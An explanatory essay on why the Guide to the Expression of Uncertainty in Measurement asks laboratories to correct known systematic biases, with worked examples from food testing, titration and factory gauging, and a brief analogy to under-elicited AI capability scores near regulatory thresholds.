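# Why the GUM asks for known systematic effects to be corrected, and when a bias may be left uncorrected

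## Bias, correction and uncertainty: the terms and a worked case

Repeated readings of the same thing scatter, and a systematic effect in the instrument or the method can also shift them all in one direction. Averaging the readings reduces the scatter but not the shift, which is called bias, so laboratories usually apply a correction, which means they estimate the bias and remove it from the result. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the international reference on how to state the quality of a measured result, assumes that laboratories correct for every significant systematic effect they know about. Many don't, because they find the correction too expensive or too uncertain to be worth making, because they measure a quantity that exists only as the outcome of a prescribed procedure, or because regulations determine how they must treat bias.

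### The terms

The other terms depend on the measurand, the particular quantity that someone sets out to measure. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current edition of the GUM, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition if a millimetre either way does not matter. If micrometres matter, the laboratory has to specify a temperature and an air pressure to define a single length, since a metre of steel grows by roughly 12 micrometres for each degree of warming.

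Error is the result minus the value of the measurand. Nobody can know it exactly, because that would require already knowing the value. Part of it comes from random effects, which are small, unpredictable changes in conditions that shift readings up or down and average out to zero in the long run. The rest comes from systematic effects, which shift every reading in the same way. The standard example is a voltmeter across a resistor of high resistance. The meter draws a little current, which lowers the voltage being measured. If a constant current is fed through a 1 megohm resistor with a 10 megohm meter across it, every reading is 10/11 of the undisturbed voltage, about 9% low, no matter how many readings the technician takes.

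The bias is the estimated size of that error, with its sign, so here it is −9%. To compensate for the bias, the laboratory applies a correction, which is either a value added to the result or a factor that multiplies it (here 1.1). The technician calculates this factor from the two resistances, which are known only approximately, so the correction is slightly uncertain too. JCGM includes that uncertainty in the uncertainty of the corrected voltage.

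Uncertainty, unlike error, describes what somebody knows about the measurand. It is the spread of the values they could reasonably attribute to it. Expressed as a standard deviation, this spread is the standard uncertainty, u. A laboratory may get u from the scatter of its own repeated readings (a Type A evaluation) or from other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or long experience with a material (a Type B evaluation). Multiplying u by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, gives the expanded uncertainty U = ku, which defines an interval around the result. If the values follow a normal distribution, the interval for k = 2 contains about 95% of them.

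JCGM points out that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty, so a badly wrong result can have a very small U. It is less of a problem when a result with a large uncertainty happens to be almost exactly right.

### A toxin near the legal limit

Suppose that a food laboratory tests a batch of grain for a toxin, and that the law allows at most 10 µg/kg, ten micrograms of toxin per kilogram of grain. The laboratory washes the toxin out of a ground sample with a solvent and measures what comes out. It reads 8.5 µg/kg. It also knows, from trials in which it added a known dose of toxin to clean grain, that the method reports only 80% of what is there. Analytical chemists call this fraction the recovery, R. The best estimate of what the grain contains is then

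8.5 / 0.80 = 10.6 µg/kg

Correcting the result moves the batch from within the legal limit to over it. The bias is −2.1 µg/kg, and multiplying the result by 1.25 corrects it. A factor suits this case better than a fixed addition because the loss grows with the toxin content. For grain that held 20 µg/kg, the result would be 4 µg/kg too low. The correction assumes that the measurand is the toxin in the grain. If it were the toxin that this procedure extracts, 8.5 µg/kg would be the right answer and would need no correction.

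Measuring again would not help. Write reading number k as

xₖ = Y + b + eₖ

where Y is the true content of the grain, b is the bias and eₖ is the random error of that one reading. The average of n readings is Y + b plus the average of the random errors. That last term has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading, and it fades as n grows. The bias is the same in every reading, so averaging returns it whole. The table takes σ = 0.6 µg/kg and, to keep the arithmetic clean, a recovery of exactly 80%.

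| Readings averaged | Standard uncertainty from scatter (µg/kg) | Typical distance from the true content, root mean square (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.15 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 2.13 |

Taking a hundred times as many measurements reduces the distance from the true value by less than 4%, while the uncertainty that the laboratory would calculate from its scatter falls tenfold. To detect the bias, the laboratory needs something whose value it already knows. Here it uses the measured dose in the recovery trials; elsewhere it may be a calibrated weight or a certified reference material.

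The correction has a price, which shows up in the uncertainty. Say the laboratory averages four readings, so that u(x) = 0.30, and its trials fix the recovery at 0.80 with a standard uncertainty of 0.04. For a quotient, the relative uncertainties add as squares:

u(y)/y = √[(0.30/8.5)² + (0.04/0.80)²] = 0.061

This makes u(y) = 0.65 and, with k = 2, U = 1.3 µg/kg. The laboratory can report 10.6 ± 1.3, or leave the bias uncorrected and report 8.5 ± 0.6. The second interval is less than half as wide only because it leaves out the bias, which matters most here. Assuming a normal distribution, 10.6 ± 1.3 implies a chance of about 83% that the grain exceeds the limit, while 8.5 ± 0.6, taken at face value, implies a chance of less than one in a million.

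The scatter among the recovery trials is random. Once the laboratory writes their average, 0.80, into its worksheet, any error in that average shifts every later result in the same direction. JCGM gives this kind of change from random to systematic as a reason for not classifying uncertainties themselves as "random" or "systematic".

Whether 10.6 ± 1.3 counts as a violation depends on the decision rule, the agreed way of allowing for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a short introduction to the GUM and its companion documents, treats the choice of rule as a balance between the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item and the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. The simplest rule ignores U and compares the reported number with the limit, so the correction alone determines whether the grain is accepted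 or rejected.

### The GUM and its hold on laboratories

Seven international organisations first issued the GUM in 1993, among them the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the standards body ISO and the world unions of chemists and physicists. They set up JCGM in 1997 to maintain it, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) joined as the eighth member in 2005. The GUM is guidance without legal force, but laboratories have reason to follow it because of accreditation, in which an official body checks that a laboratory is competent. UKAS's *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023) explains to British laboratories that the standard ISO/IEC 17025 is the international basis for accreditation. That standard requires laboratories that calibrate instruments to evaluate their uncertainty, and ILAC's policy on calibration (2020)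 requires accreditation bodies to ensure that they do so in compliance with the GUM. Since the members of ILAC's arrangement accept one another's accredited results across borders, a laboratory also has a commercial reason to comply. Testing laboratories, such as the one with the grain, have more choice. ILAC (2021) lets them use the GUM or guides for their own field, and considers the guide from the chemists' networks Eurachem and CITAC more relevant in chemistry. They must still report an uncertainty when it affects conformity to a limit, as it does for the grain result of 10.6 against a limit of 10.

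The edition in force, JCGM 100:2008, is the 1995 text with minor corrections. BIPM's *GUM* page still lists it, now with an Amendment 1 dated 2026. The amendment concerns nonlinear measurement models, where uncertainty in an input can shift the estimate as well as widen its interval. The committee draft, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), changes a note on how to calculate the estimate and one worked example, but not the clauses on correction. Dividing by the recovery makes the grain model nonlinear, but the extra term is only (8.5/0.80³) × 0.04², or 0.03 µg/kg, compared with an uncertainty of 0.65 µg/kg. According to the minutes of JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025), ILAC's delegate worried that the change might require 10,000 calibration laboratories to revisit their calculations. The convener of the GUM working group answered that routine calibrations rarely involve the terms in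 question.

JCGM has worked on a full replacement for the GUM before. Slides from AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, trace the project through a 2012 journal article and a committee draft provisionally numbered JCGM 100:201X. The project did not replace the old text, and later AIST slides report a decision to keep the GUM as part 3 of a larger suite. At a January 2025 meeting, JCGM's position was that it had no plans for a comprehensive revision, though the convener suggested further technical updates and ISO's delegate described a deeper revision as already planned. A year later, most of the other planned revisions to the suite were at an early stage, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). There is more active disagreement over the word "uncertainty", which one camp in the committee wants to redefine as the doubt that remains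 after a measurement. The draft vocabulary that JCGM agreed in January 2026 to put to a vote keeps the older definition, which is based on the spread of values.

### AI capability scores

People who test AI models face a choice much like the grain laboratory's. They set a model tasks in areas such as programming, biology or hacking, and report a capability score, such as the share of tasks it solves. The score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing power and further training that testers use to draw out what the model can do. Poor tools or too few attempts lead to under-elicitation, a score below the model's real capability, much as a weak solvent leaves toxin behind in the grain. The size of the shortfall varies from test to test. As with the grain, the result is compared with a limit. Developers and regulators set capability thresholds at which they require extra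 safeguards, and a model that scores just under a threshold may in fact be over it. Metrologists have begun to take an interest, and after a workshop on AI in November 2025, JCGM's working group on the GUM wanted the two fields to share a terminology. But the grain laboratory has its trials and its 80%, while a tester of AI models may have little more than a suspicion that the score is low. Do the reasons that allow a laboratory to leave a known bias uncorrected also allow that tester to leave the score unadjusted?

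## The GUM's rule and the reasons for it, 1980 to 1995

The rule that laboratories should correct known biases grew out of a disagreement about how to combine uncertainties. National laboratories had no common method in the 1970s, and in 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked BIPM to find one. BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories and had 21 replies by early 1979. According to JCGM's foreword to the GUM, almost all of them wanted an agreed international procedure, but they could not agree on what it should be.

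### "Safe" uncertainties and INC-1

According to JCGM, older methods of evaluating uncertainty shared two ideas. The first was that a stated uncertainty should be "safe", meaning never too small. Since nobody could evaluate it with much confidence, laboratories often made it deliberately large. The second was that random and systematic uncertainties differ in nature, so laboratories had to combine each kind in its own way and report the two separately. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), for example, gave separate recommendations for systematic error and imprecision.

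Adding up worst-case limits is simple and cautious, but it can overstate the uncertainty. Suppose that ten independent effects could each shift a result by up to 1 unit in either direction. Adding the limits gives ±10 units, but the error would be that large only if all ten effects reached their limits in the same direction at once. If every value within the limits is equally likely, each effect has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58 units, and the ten together have a standard deviation of 1.8 units. With k = 2, this gives ±3.7 units. The ±10 interval is nearly three times as wide, and a reader who sees only that interval cannot tell how much of its width is excess.

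In October 1980 BIPM brought together experts from 11 national laboratories, who agreed on Recommendation INC-1 (1980). They recommended that laboratories sort the components of uncertainty by how they evaluated them (the origin of Type A and Type B), express each component as a standard deviation, and combine them by adding variances, the squares of the standard deviations. Laboratories that multiply the total by a factor must state the factor. The experts also advised against the term "systematic uncertainty", which they considered misleading. CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981, reaffirmed it in 1986, and left it to ISO to develop a detailed guide, which became the GUM. NIST, the successor to NBS, based its own policy of October 1992 on the same approach, a year before the GUM came out.

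The five paragraphs of INC-1 don't mention correction, but the scheme needs it. A standard deviation describes spread around a central value, so it can't express a laboratory's knowledge that its results are 3 units too low. Under the older practice, the laboratory could have added 3 units to its safe limit, but under INC-1 the obvious solution is to correct the result itself.

### How binding the rule is

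The GUM states the rule in three passages. Under clause 3.2.3, a laboratory that has recognized a systematic effect can estimate its size and, if it is significant for the accuracy required, "can" apply a correction. The GUM assumes that after correction the expected error from that effect is zero. In clause 3.2.4, it assumes that the laboratory has corrected its result for all recognized significant systematic effects and has made every effort to identify such effects. The strongest wording is in a note to clause 6.3.1, which is otherwise about choosing the coverage factor k. There the GUM describes laboratories that leave out a known correction and enlarge the uncertainty to compensate. It says that laboratories should avoid this, and should leave out corrections for known significant effects "only in very special circumstances".

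Pavese (2012), in *Corrections and input quantities in GUM-compliant models*, treats the rule as a requirement, though he acknowledges that the GUM allows exceptions. The GUM's own wording is milder. Its drafters assume correction, say that it "should" be made, and elsewhere say that the GUM "recommends" it. They work through only one exception, a calibration curve for which individual corrections would cost too much. Their glossary includes an entry for "uncorrected result", with the advice to make clear whether a reported result is corrected. So the GUM does not prohibit a laboratory from reporting an uncorrected value that is labelled as such.

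But the uncertainty calculation still depends on the assumption in clause 3.2.4. A reader takes 8.5 ± 0.6 µg/kg to mean that the true toxin content probably lies between 7.9 and 9.1 µg/kg. If the laboratory knows that it recovers only 80% of the toxin and has not corrected for this, that reading is wrong, whatever the GUM permits. The rule is more a condition for interpreting U in this way than a command.

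### The reasons for correcting

The most basic reason is that a result should be the best estimate of the measurand. The GUM asks for this in clause E.2.1, along with the best evaluation of the uncertainty. If the grain laboratory reported 8.5 µg/kg, it would not be giving its best estimate, because it believes the batch holds 10.6 µg/kg.

That is persuasive when the laboratory knows the bias well. To see what happens when it doesn't, let b be the true bias, u(b) the standard uncertainty with which the laboratory has estimated it, and u the standard uncertainty from everything else. The average squared error is then

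uncorrected: u² + b²

corrected: u² + u(b)²

Correcting brings results closer to the truth on average only if u(b) is smaller than the size of b. The grain laboratory easily meets this condition, since its bias is 2.1 µg/kg and u(b) is about 0.5 µg/kg. If its recovery trials had been so poor that u(b) was 3 µg/kg, applying their average as a correction would move results further from the truth on average. Pavese argues with such cases in mind that making an uncertain correction can be a wrong decision, and that enlarging the uncertainty is much less risky than changing the measured value.

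The GUM treats probability as a degree of belief, which suggests an answer. A best estimate in that sense draws on everything the laboratory knows, including its experience with similar methods as well as its latest trials. A laboratory with poor trials and long experience of recoveries near 100% should make a smaller correction than the trials alone suggest, but the correction needn't be zero. The reason for correcting still holds, but "best estimate" can't simply mean the reading minus the latest figure for the bias.

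Combining standard uncertainties requires the assumption that each remaining error has an expected value of zero. If a known bias b is left uncorrected, the typical error is √(u² + b²), but the stated uncertainty covers only u. For the uncorrected grain result, averaged over four readings, u is 0.30 µg/kg and the typical error is 2.15 µg/kg, about seven times as large.

Pavese calls the assumption very strong and thinks it holds only if corrections are exact. He points to comparisons between laboratories, in which a large proportion of results disagree. He asks for more exactness than is needed, because U already includes the uncertainty of the correction.

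The assumption requires that the laboratory has no remaining reason to expect an error in one direction. This does not prove that the error is near zero, since the disagreements show that laboratories overlook effects. Pavese's remedy is to treat each correction like any other input to the calculation, with its own expected value and uncertainty. The estimate still shifts by the expected correction, so his remedy changes how the correction enters the calculation but keeps the principle of correcting for known systematic effects.

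Clause E.2.3 concerns people who use a result in their own measurements. They need a realistic uncertainty to combine with others, and an inflated one misleads them. Suppose that a laboratory calibrates a set of weights on a balance that reads 3 mg low, and that it knows this bias exactly. Each calibration has an independent standard uncertainty of 1 mg, so U = 2 mg. The laboratory does not correct the bias and instead states U = 2 + 3 = 5 mg. A customer who follows the GUM halves this to get a standard uncertainty of 2.5 mg, then combines the uncertainties of the weights as if their errors were independent.

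| What the customer wants to know | Error left by the bias (mg) | U from the padded figures (mg) | U if the laboratory had corrected (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of one weight | 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Total mass of ten weights | 30 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| Difference between two weights | 0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

The padding covers the bias for one weight. For ten weights together it covers barely half the total bias, because biases add up in full while independent errors partly cancel. The bias cancels in the difference between two weights, so the padded uncertainty is two and a half times too large. No single amount of padding would suit all three uses, but the customer could handle each of them if the certificate gave the uncorrected mass, the 3 mg bias and the 2 mg uncertainty separately. This is therefore a reason not to hide a bias inside U, but a much weaker reason not to leave it uncorrected and say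 so. Similarly, JCGM asks laboratories to list all corrections and their sources so that others can update the result later.

JCGM argues in clause E.2.1 that nobody can normally say whether it is safer to overstate an uncertainty or to understate it. If it is too small, people trust the result too much, sometimes with disastrous consequences, but if it is too large, they may buy needlessly expensive instruments, throw away good products or turn down a competent laboratory.

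The word "normally" matters because the person measuring sometimes does know how the result will be used. A calibration laboratory rarely knows what its customers will do with a weight, but a food authority knows exactly what it will do with the grain result, and may well consider a poisoned consumer worse than a wasted batch. The argument is therefore weaker for the person who decides what to do with a result than for the person who measures. Clause E.2.2 allows users to multiply the uncertainty by a factor that suits their needs, as long as someone has first evaluated the uncertainty realistically and states the factor, so that others can undo the multiplication.

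The note to clause 6.3.1 also distinguishes evaluating an uncertainty from setting a safety limit. An uncertainty describes what the laboratory knows about the grain, whereas a safety limit reflects how much risk somebody is willing to accept. If the laboratory pads its uncertainty and the authority then adds its own margin, the batch has to clear both margins, and the authority knows the size of only its own.

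Padding the uncertainty isn't reliably safe either. If the grain laboratory left its result at 8.5 and added the bias of 2.1 to its U of 0.6, it would report 8.5 ± 2.7 µg/kg, an interval from 5.8 to 11.2. The corrected interval runs from 9.3 to 11.9. The padded interval is twice as wide, but it omits the highest plausible values, which are the ones that matter for health, and includes many low values that the laboratory has good reason to reject.

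### Recognized, suspected and unrecognized effects

All of this applies only when the laboratory knows about the effect. Often it is unaware of the effect or only suspects it, and the GUM treats these situations differently.

Under clause 3.3.2, a laboratory cannot include an unrecognized effect in the uncertainty. It can only look for such effects, which is why clause 3.2.4 calls for every effort to identify them. Comparing results with those of other laboratories or methods can expose some of them.

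A suspected effect is one that the laboratory believes may exist, without having established its size or perhaps even its direction. In clause E.4.4, JCGM says that if the laboratory thinks an offset is possible and might be significant, it can describe the offset by a probability distribution, "however simply constructed", from whatever knowledge led to the suspicion. JCGM thereby rejects the argument of some metrologists that a fixed but unknown offset needs separate treatment because it doesn't vary and so has no statistics. The example is a procedure that calculates one quantity from a power series whose later terms nobody knows exactly. The inexact terms shift every result by the same amount, so repeating the measurement won't reveal the shift. The laboratory can include this effect in the uncertainty only if it accepts degrees of belief, and not just observed frequencies, as probabilities.

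In the simplest case, the offset is equally likely to lie anywhere between −a and +a. Its expected value is then zero, so the laboratory leaves the result uncorrected and includes a standard uncertainty of a/√3 for the offset.

JCGM answers the objection that such a distribution is guesswork by saying that it expresses what knowledge there is. It adds that statistics from small samples are less reliable than they look, since a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%. This is a fair answer when the laboratory has some basis for its limits, but less convincing when it has none. Pavese asks why someone who knows nothing about an offset should take the centre of the range as its expected value, and he thinks it is rarely justified to assume that positive and negative effects balance. His criticism applies to the habit of writing down zero for every doubtful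 correction. Clause E.4.4 doesn't require this, since the distribution can favour one side if the evidence does.

### Effects that can push only one way

Clause F.2.4.4 gives two examples of effects that can shift a result in only one direction. One is titration, in which a chemist measures the concentration of a substance by adding a reagent until a signal, such as a change of colour, shows that the reaction is complete. The signal appears only after the chemist has added enough reagent, so the chemist always adds slightly too much, by an amount that is unknown in any particular titration.

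Suppose that the excess z lies somewhere between 0 and C, with all values equally likely. Its expected value is the middle of the range, C/2. The average of z² over the range is C²/3, so the variance is

C²/3 − (C/2)² = C²/12

In JCGM's calculation, the chemist subtracts C/2 from the amount of reagent added and includes a standard uncertainty of C/√12. If the reagent falls in drops of 0.05 mL, C is 0.05 mL. If the chemist has added 20.00 mL when the colour changes, the best estimate of the amount needed is therefore 19.975 mL, with a standard uncertainty of 0.014 mL from the overshoot.

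The correction will almost never be exactly right, and it makes the result worse when the true excess is close to zero, but it reduces the error on average. The typical error is C/√3, or 0.029 mL, without the correction and half that with it. Leaving the result at 20.00 mL would amount to assuming an excess of zero, which is at the very edge of the range.

The correction depends on the assumed distribution, though sometimes only slightly. JCGM also considers an excess that follows the upper half of a normal distribution, so that small overshoots are more likely than large ones. If σ is the standard deviation of the full normal curve, the expected excess is σ√(2/π), about 0.80σ. Choosing σ so that 95% of overshoots are smaller than 0.05 mL gives a correction of 0.020 mL instead of 0.025 mL, a difference well within the uncertainty. An error in C matters more, because doubling C doubles the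 correction.

The other example involves measuring the height of a column of liquid with a device that may lean slightly. A leaning device always gives too large a height. If the lean is a small angle β in a fixed vertical plane, with expected value zero and standard uncertainty u(β), the measured height l is too large by an expected l·u(β)²/2. For a height of 1,000 mm and a u(β) of 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, this is 0.05 mm. The GUM's formula subtracts this amount even though the most probable error is zero, because the device is most likely to be upright. The standard uncertainty of the correction is 0.07 mm, which is larger than the correction itself. Correcting still lowers the typical error from 0.087 mm to 0.071 mm, because the 0.05 mm is an average over the possible angles and not a noisy estimate from a few trials.

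The GUM's own examples include corrections for errors whose exact size nobody knows, and one correction that is smaller than its uncertainty. The laboratory needs a defensible expected value for the error, which it has in both examples because the physics determines the error's direction and the equipment limits its size.

### Corrections too small to matter

Under clause 3.4.4, a laboratory may ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the combined standard uncertainty of the result. It may also ignore the uncertainty of a correction if that adds nothing significant to the total. Clause 3.2.3 uses a different criterion, the accuracy that the measurement requires. For example, a laboratory need not correct the length of a slightly warm steel bar if an error of a millimetre either way is acceptable.

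JCGM gives no number for "insignificant", but the effect of ignoring a bias can be calculated. Ignoring a bias b raises the typical error from u to u√(1 + (b/u)²). A bias one tenth of u adds 0.5%, one of three tenths adds 4%, and one as large as u adds 41%. If the chemist's other sources of uncertainty come to 0.2 mL, an overshoot of 0.025 mL adds less than 1% to the typical error and isn't worth correcting.

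Ten ignored corrections of 0.1u each add up to u if they all have the same sign. Averaging also makes a bias matter more relative to u, because it reduces u but not the bias. If random scatter is the only other source of uncertainty, a bias of one tenth of u for a single reading equals u for the average of a hundred readings. In its 2023 introduction to the GUM, JCGM warns that omitting sources that contribute meaningfully to the uncertainty can make results incompatible or lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets a limit. According to Pavese, CITAC recommends correcting even for effects that are not significant.

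## Factory measurement in the 1990s: corrections that cost too much

Some biases are large enough to matter but not worth correcting, because the correction costs more than it saves. JCGM acknowledges this in clause F.2.4.5, which concerns instruments whose bias changes over their range. A temperature sensor may need one correction at 20 °C and a different one at 80 °C, each with its own uncertainty. A user who takes thousands of readings would have to find and apply the right correction and its uncertainty for each one, which can be too expensive.

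To avoid correcting each reading separately, some users leave every reading uncorrected and quote one interval for the whole range, equal to the largest expanded uncertainty plus the largest correction. The note to clause 6.3.1 discourages this padding. JCGM suggests correcting every reading by the same average amount instead.

### One correction for a whole range

To find the average, the user integrates the correction b(t) over the range of interest, from t₁ to t₂, where t is the temperature or whatever else the bias depends on:

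b̄ = [1/(t₂ − t₁)] ∫ b(t) dt

Adding b̄ to each reading leaves an error wherever the right correction differs from the average. The mean square of that difference over the range counts as a variance:

u²(b̄) = [1/(t₂ − t₁)] ∫ [b(t) − b̄]² dt

The user adds two more variances, also averaged over the range: one for the uncertainty of the individual corrections and one for all other sources of uncertainty. The square root of the total is the standard uncertainty of every reading.

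Suppose that a sensor needs a correction that rises evenly from 0 to 0.4 °C across its range, and that u = 0.15 °C from everything else. The uncertainty of the corrections themselves is small enough to neglect. The mean correction is 0.2 °C. The right corrections spread evenly over a width of 0.4 °C, so their standard deviation is 0.4/√12, or 0.115 °C, and the standard uncertainty is

√(0.15² + 0.115²) = 0.19 °C

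With k = 2 this gives about ±0.38 °C. The table compares it with other ways of treating the same sensor.

| What the user does | Corrections needed | Interval (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves readings uncorrected and adds the largest correction to the largest U | None | ±0.70 |
| Applies one mean correction | 1 | ±0.38 |
| Applies one mean correction to each half of the range | 2 | ±0.32 |
| Corrects every reading individually | One per reading | ±0.30 |

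One correction gives four fifths of the possible improvement, and a second brings the interval close to the best the sensor allows.

JCGM requires a clear statement of what U represents in such a case, and the example shows why. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ±0.38 °C contains the true temperature about 96% of the time, averaged over the range. Coverage is 99% in the middle but only 88% at either end, where the mean correction is wrong by 0.2 °C. The mean correction therefore suits someone who uses the whole range but could mislead someone who always works at the hot end. The padded interval of ±0.70 °C covers at least 97% everywhere.

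### Bias on the factory floor

Even a single fixed correction has to be applied to every reading, which can be impractical. In its 1994 guidelines for its own staff, NIST strongly recommends correcting for all significant effects but acknowledges that limited resources may make this impractical. In that case, it says, staff should still follow the rest of the guidelines as far as they can. This is advice, because NIST treats only the passages quoted from its 1992 policy as policy.

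The problem was most common in factories. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) drew on experience at NIST and the aircraft maker Boeing. In one example, a manufacturer's position indicators all read about 0.5% too high, with a standard deviation of only 0.1% between indicators. The customer needs them to be accurate to within 1%, so they are good enough without correction, and adjusting the production process or correcting each unit may be expensive. In another example, temperature or air pressure affects an automated instrument that has no sensor for it. The user knows about the bias but cannot access the software to correct it, and may be able to change only the limits within which the instrument accepts a part.

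Operators could sometimes correct readings with pencil and paper, but this took time and led to mistakes when there were many measurements. A mistake can be worse than no correction, since an operator who gets the sign wrong doubles the bias.

Phillips and colleagues still strongly recommended correction. For factories that could not manage it, they wanted a way of stating the result that met five conditions. The stated uncertainty must be no smaller than it would have been with the correction, and not excessively larger. It must become the GUM's ordinary uncertainty once someone applies the correction. The stated interval must contain the true value at least as often as the corrected interval would, however large the bias. Other people must be able to use both the bias and the uncertainty in their own calculations. Finally, the method must be simple and cheap, since otherwise the factory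 might as well correct its readings.

Their solution is to shift the interval and leave the reading alone. They take a machine that measures parts 100 mm long. Fifteen measurements of a reference standard average 4.0 µm below its calibrated value, so the bias is −4.0 µm. The scatter of the fifteen measurements, the uncertainty of the standard and all other sources together give a standard uncertainty of 5.3 µm, or U = 10.6 µm with k = 2. To correct the bias, the factory would add 4.0 µm to each reading and state ±10.6 µm. If it doesn't correct, it states the reading with +14.6 µm and −6.6 µm. Take a reading of 99.9900 mm:

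corrected: 99.9940 ± 0.0106 mm, or 99.9834 to 100.0046 mm

uncorrected: 99.9900 mm, +0.0146/−0.0066 mm, or 99.9834 to 100.0046 mm

The two intervals are identical. The factory has fully accounted for the bias by doing the calculation once, for the interval, instead of for every part. However, the readings are still 4 µm too low on average, so anyone who copies down 99.9900 mm without the interval loses the correction.

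Phillips and colleagues therefore ask the factory to state the signed bias and the standard uncertainty as well. Their next example shows the benefit. The part's length refers to 20 °C, but the factory averages 25 °C, and the part expands more than the machine's scale does. Readings are therefore 6.5 µm too high on average, with a standard uncertainty of 8.0 µm. If both effects are present, the biases partly cancel:

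bias: −4.0 + 6.5 = +2.5 µm

standard uncertainty: √(5.3² + 8.0²) = 9.6 µm

The result is the reading with +16.7 µm and −21.7 µm. Someone given two padded ± figures could not have seen the cancellation.

Correcting each part individually may reduce the uncertainty only slightly. In the temperature example, the standard uncertainty of 8.0 µm includes the variation in the factory's temperature between 20 and 30 °C. Measuring that temperature each time and correcting every part to 20 °C would reduce the standard uncertainty only to 7.0 µm.

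### What the uncorrected bias costs

As long as the bias is smaller than U, the shifted interval is as wide as the corrected one. If the bias is larger, the reading lies outside its own interval. For example, if readings are too high by four times the standard uncertainty u, and k = 2, the true value probably lies between 2u and 6u below the reading, so the upper uncertainty limit is negative. Phillips and colleagues thought this would confuse practitioners, so they replaced a negative limit with zero. The interval then runs from 6u below the reading up to the reading, and is 6u wide instead of 4u.

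The extra width takes up part of the tolerance, the range of sizes that the design allows. In a fairly typical case, leaving a bias of 4u uncorrected widens the interval from 25% of the tolerance to 37.5%.

Suppose u is 10 µm and the tolerance is 160 µm, or 80 µm either side of the intended size. The factory accepts a part only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. With corrected readings, it can accept parts over a span of 120 µm. Without the correction, the span is 100 µm, and the factory rejects parts that a corrected reading would put between 40 and 60 µm too large, even though that reading would be enough to show that they are within tolerance.

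How much this costs depends on how many parts fall in that strip. Suppose corrected readings would centre on the intended size with a standard deviation of 20 µm. About 2.1% of parts are then in the strip, and if each costs $10 to replace, the average loss is 21 cents per part. Correcting a reading by hand takes 30 seconds, which costs 25 cents at $30 an hour, so leaving the bias alone is slightly cheaper. If the standard deviation were 12 µm, only 0.04% of parts would be in the strip and the loss would be less than half a cent per part. If it were 20 µm but each part cost $100, the loss would be $2.10 per part and correcting would be cheaper.

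The loss comes entirely from replacing the negative limit with zero. A factory could avoid it by keeping the negative limit, but its machine would then sometimes have to accept a part whose reading was above the tolerance. Accepting the part would be right, though hard to explain to the operator.

### When cost is a good reason

A laboratory can reasonably leave a known bias uncorrected if correcting each item's measurement is expensive and the interval, widened to allow for the bias, is still narrow enough for the decision at hand.

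The argument from cost requires a recurring expense, because a one-off cost becomes negligible when spread over thousands of results. The University of Tartu's course for chemists, *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis*, gives the example of a 10 ml pipette. Its stated tolerance of ±0.03 ml contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.017 ml. Calibration in the laboratory puts the actual volume at 10.006 ml and reduces that contribution to 0.0018 ml. The chemist calibrates the pipette once and can use the new volume in every later calculation. Similarly, a programmer at a factory that controls its own software can enter a correction once. The argument from cost was stronger in the 1990s for instruments that needed a person to correct each reading.

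A more recent version of the argument concerns the cost of finding the corrections. Font Avila (2026), in *Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments*, objects that if correction were compulsory, laboratories would have to pay for calibration at every value at which they use an instrument. He writes that some organisations seek accreditation only for the values at which their standards were calibrated.

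If nobody has measured the bias at a given value, a reliable limit on it may be enough. In Font Avila's example, a laboratory checks a coarse thermometer, with marks every 5 °C and a permitted error of ±5 °C, against a better one at 100 °C. The better thermometer needs a correction of 0.021 °C. U is 0.58 °C if the laboratory applies that correction, and 0.59 °C if it ignores the correction and assumes only that the better thermometer is within 0.10 °C of the truth. The difference is tiny because most of the uncertainty comes from reading the coarse scale by eye.

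Font Avila asks for regular calibrations, and for checks between them to show that the error has stayed within the limit. JCGM (clause F.2.4.2) lets a user who knows nothing more about the instrument treat all errors within the permitted limits as equally likely, but warns that some types of instrument tend to err in one direction over part of their range.

Whether the wider interval is acceptable depends on the use. By the method of Phillips and colleagues, a position indicator that reads 0.5% high may exceed the true value by up to 0.7% if left uncorrected, but would be within 0.2% of it if corrected. Either would satisfy a customer who needs 1%, but a customer who needs 0.5% would need the correction. More generally, Ferrero, Prioli and Salicone (2013) write in *The evaluation of uncertainty contributions due to uncompensated systematic effects* that industry can tolerate an uncorrected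 effect if the total uncertainty stays within a target fixed beforehand. NIST says in *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a page of its statistics handbook, that correcting may not make economic sense if the bias doesn't affect what the product is worth. It cites *Precision calibration of phase meters*, in which Turgel and Vecchia (1987) calculated how far off a meter could be at each of several levels of correction.

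Font Avila suggests dividing the permitted error by U, which usually gives a ratio between 3 and 10 in industrial and legal metrology. For the coarse thermometer, the ratio is 8.6 with the correction and 8.5 without. He also considers a balance with a permitted error of 2 mg at 200 g, which a laboratory checks with a standard weight. A class E2 weight is within 0.3 mg of its nominal mass, so the ratio is 6.7 and the laboratory can take the weight as 200 g. A class F1 weight may be off by 1 mg, which lowers the ratio to 2. The laboratory then has to use the mass from the calibration certificate, which raises the ratio to about 6. It can avoid this correction by buying an E2 weight.

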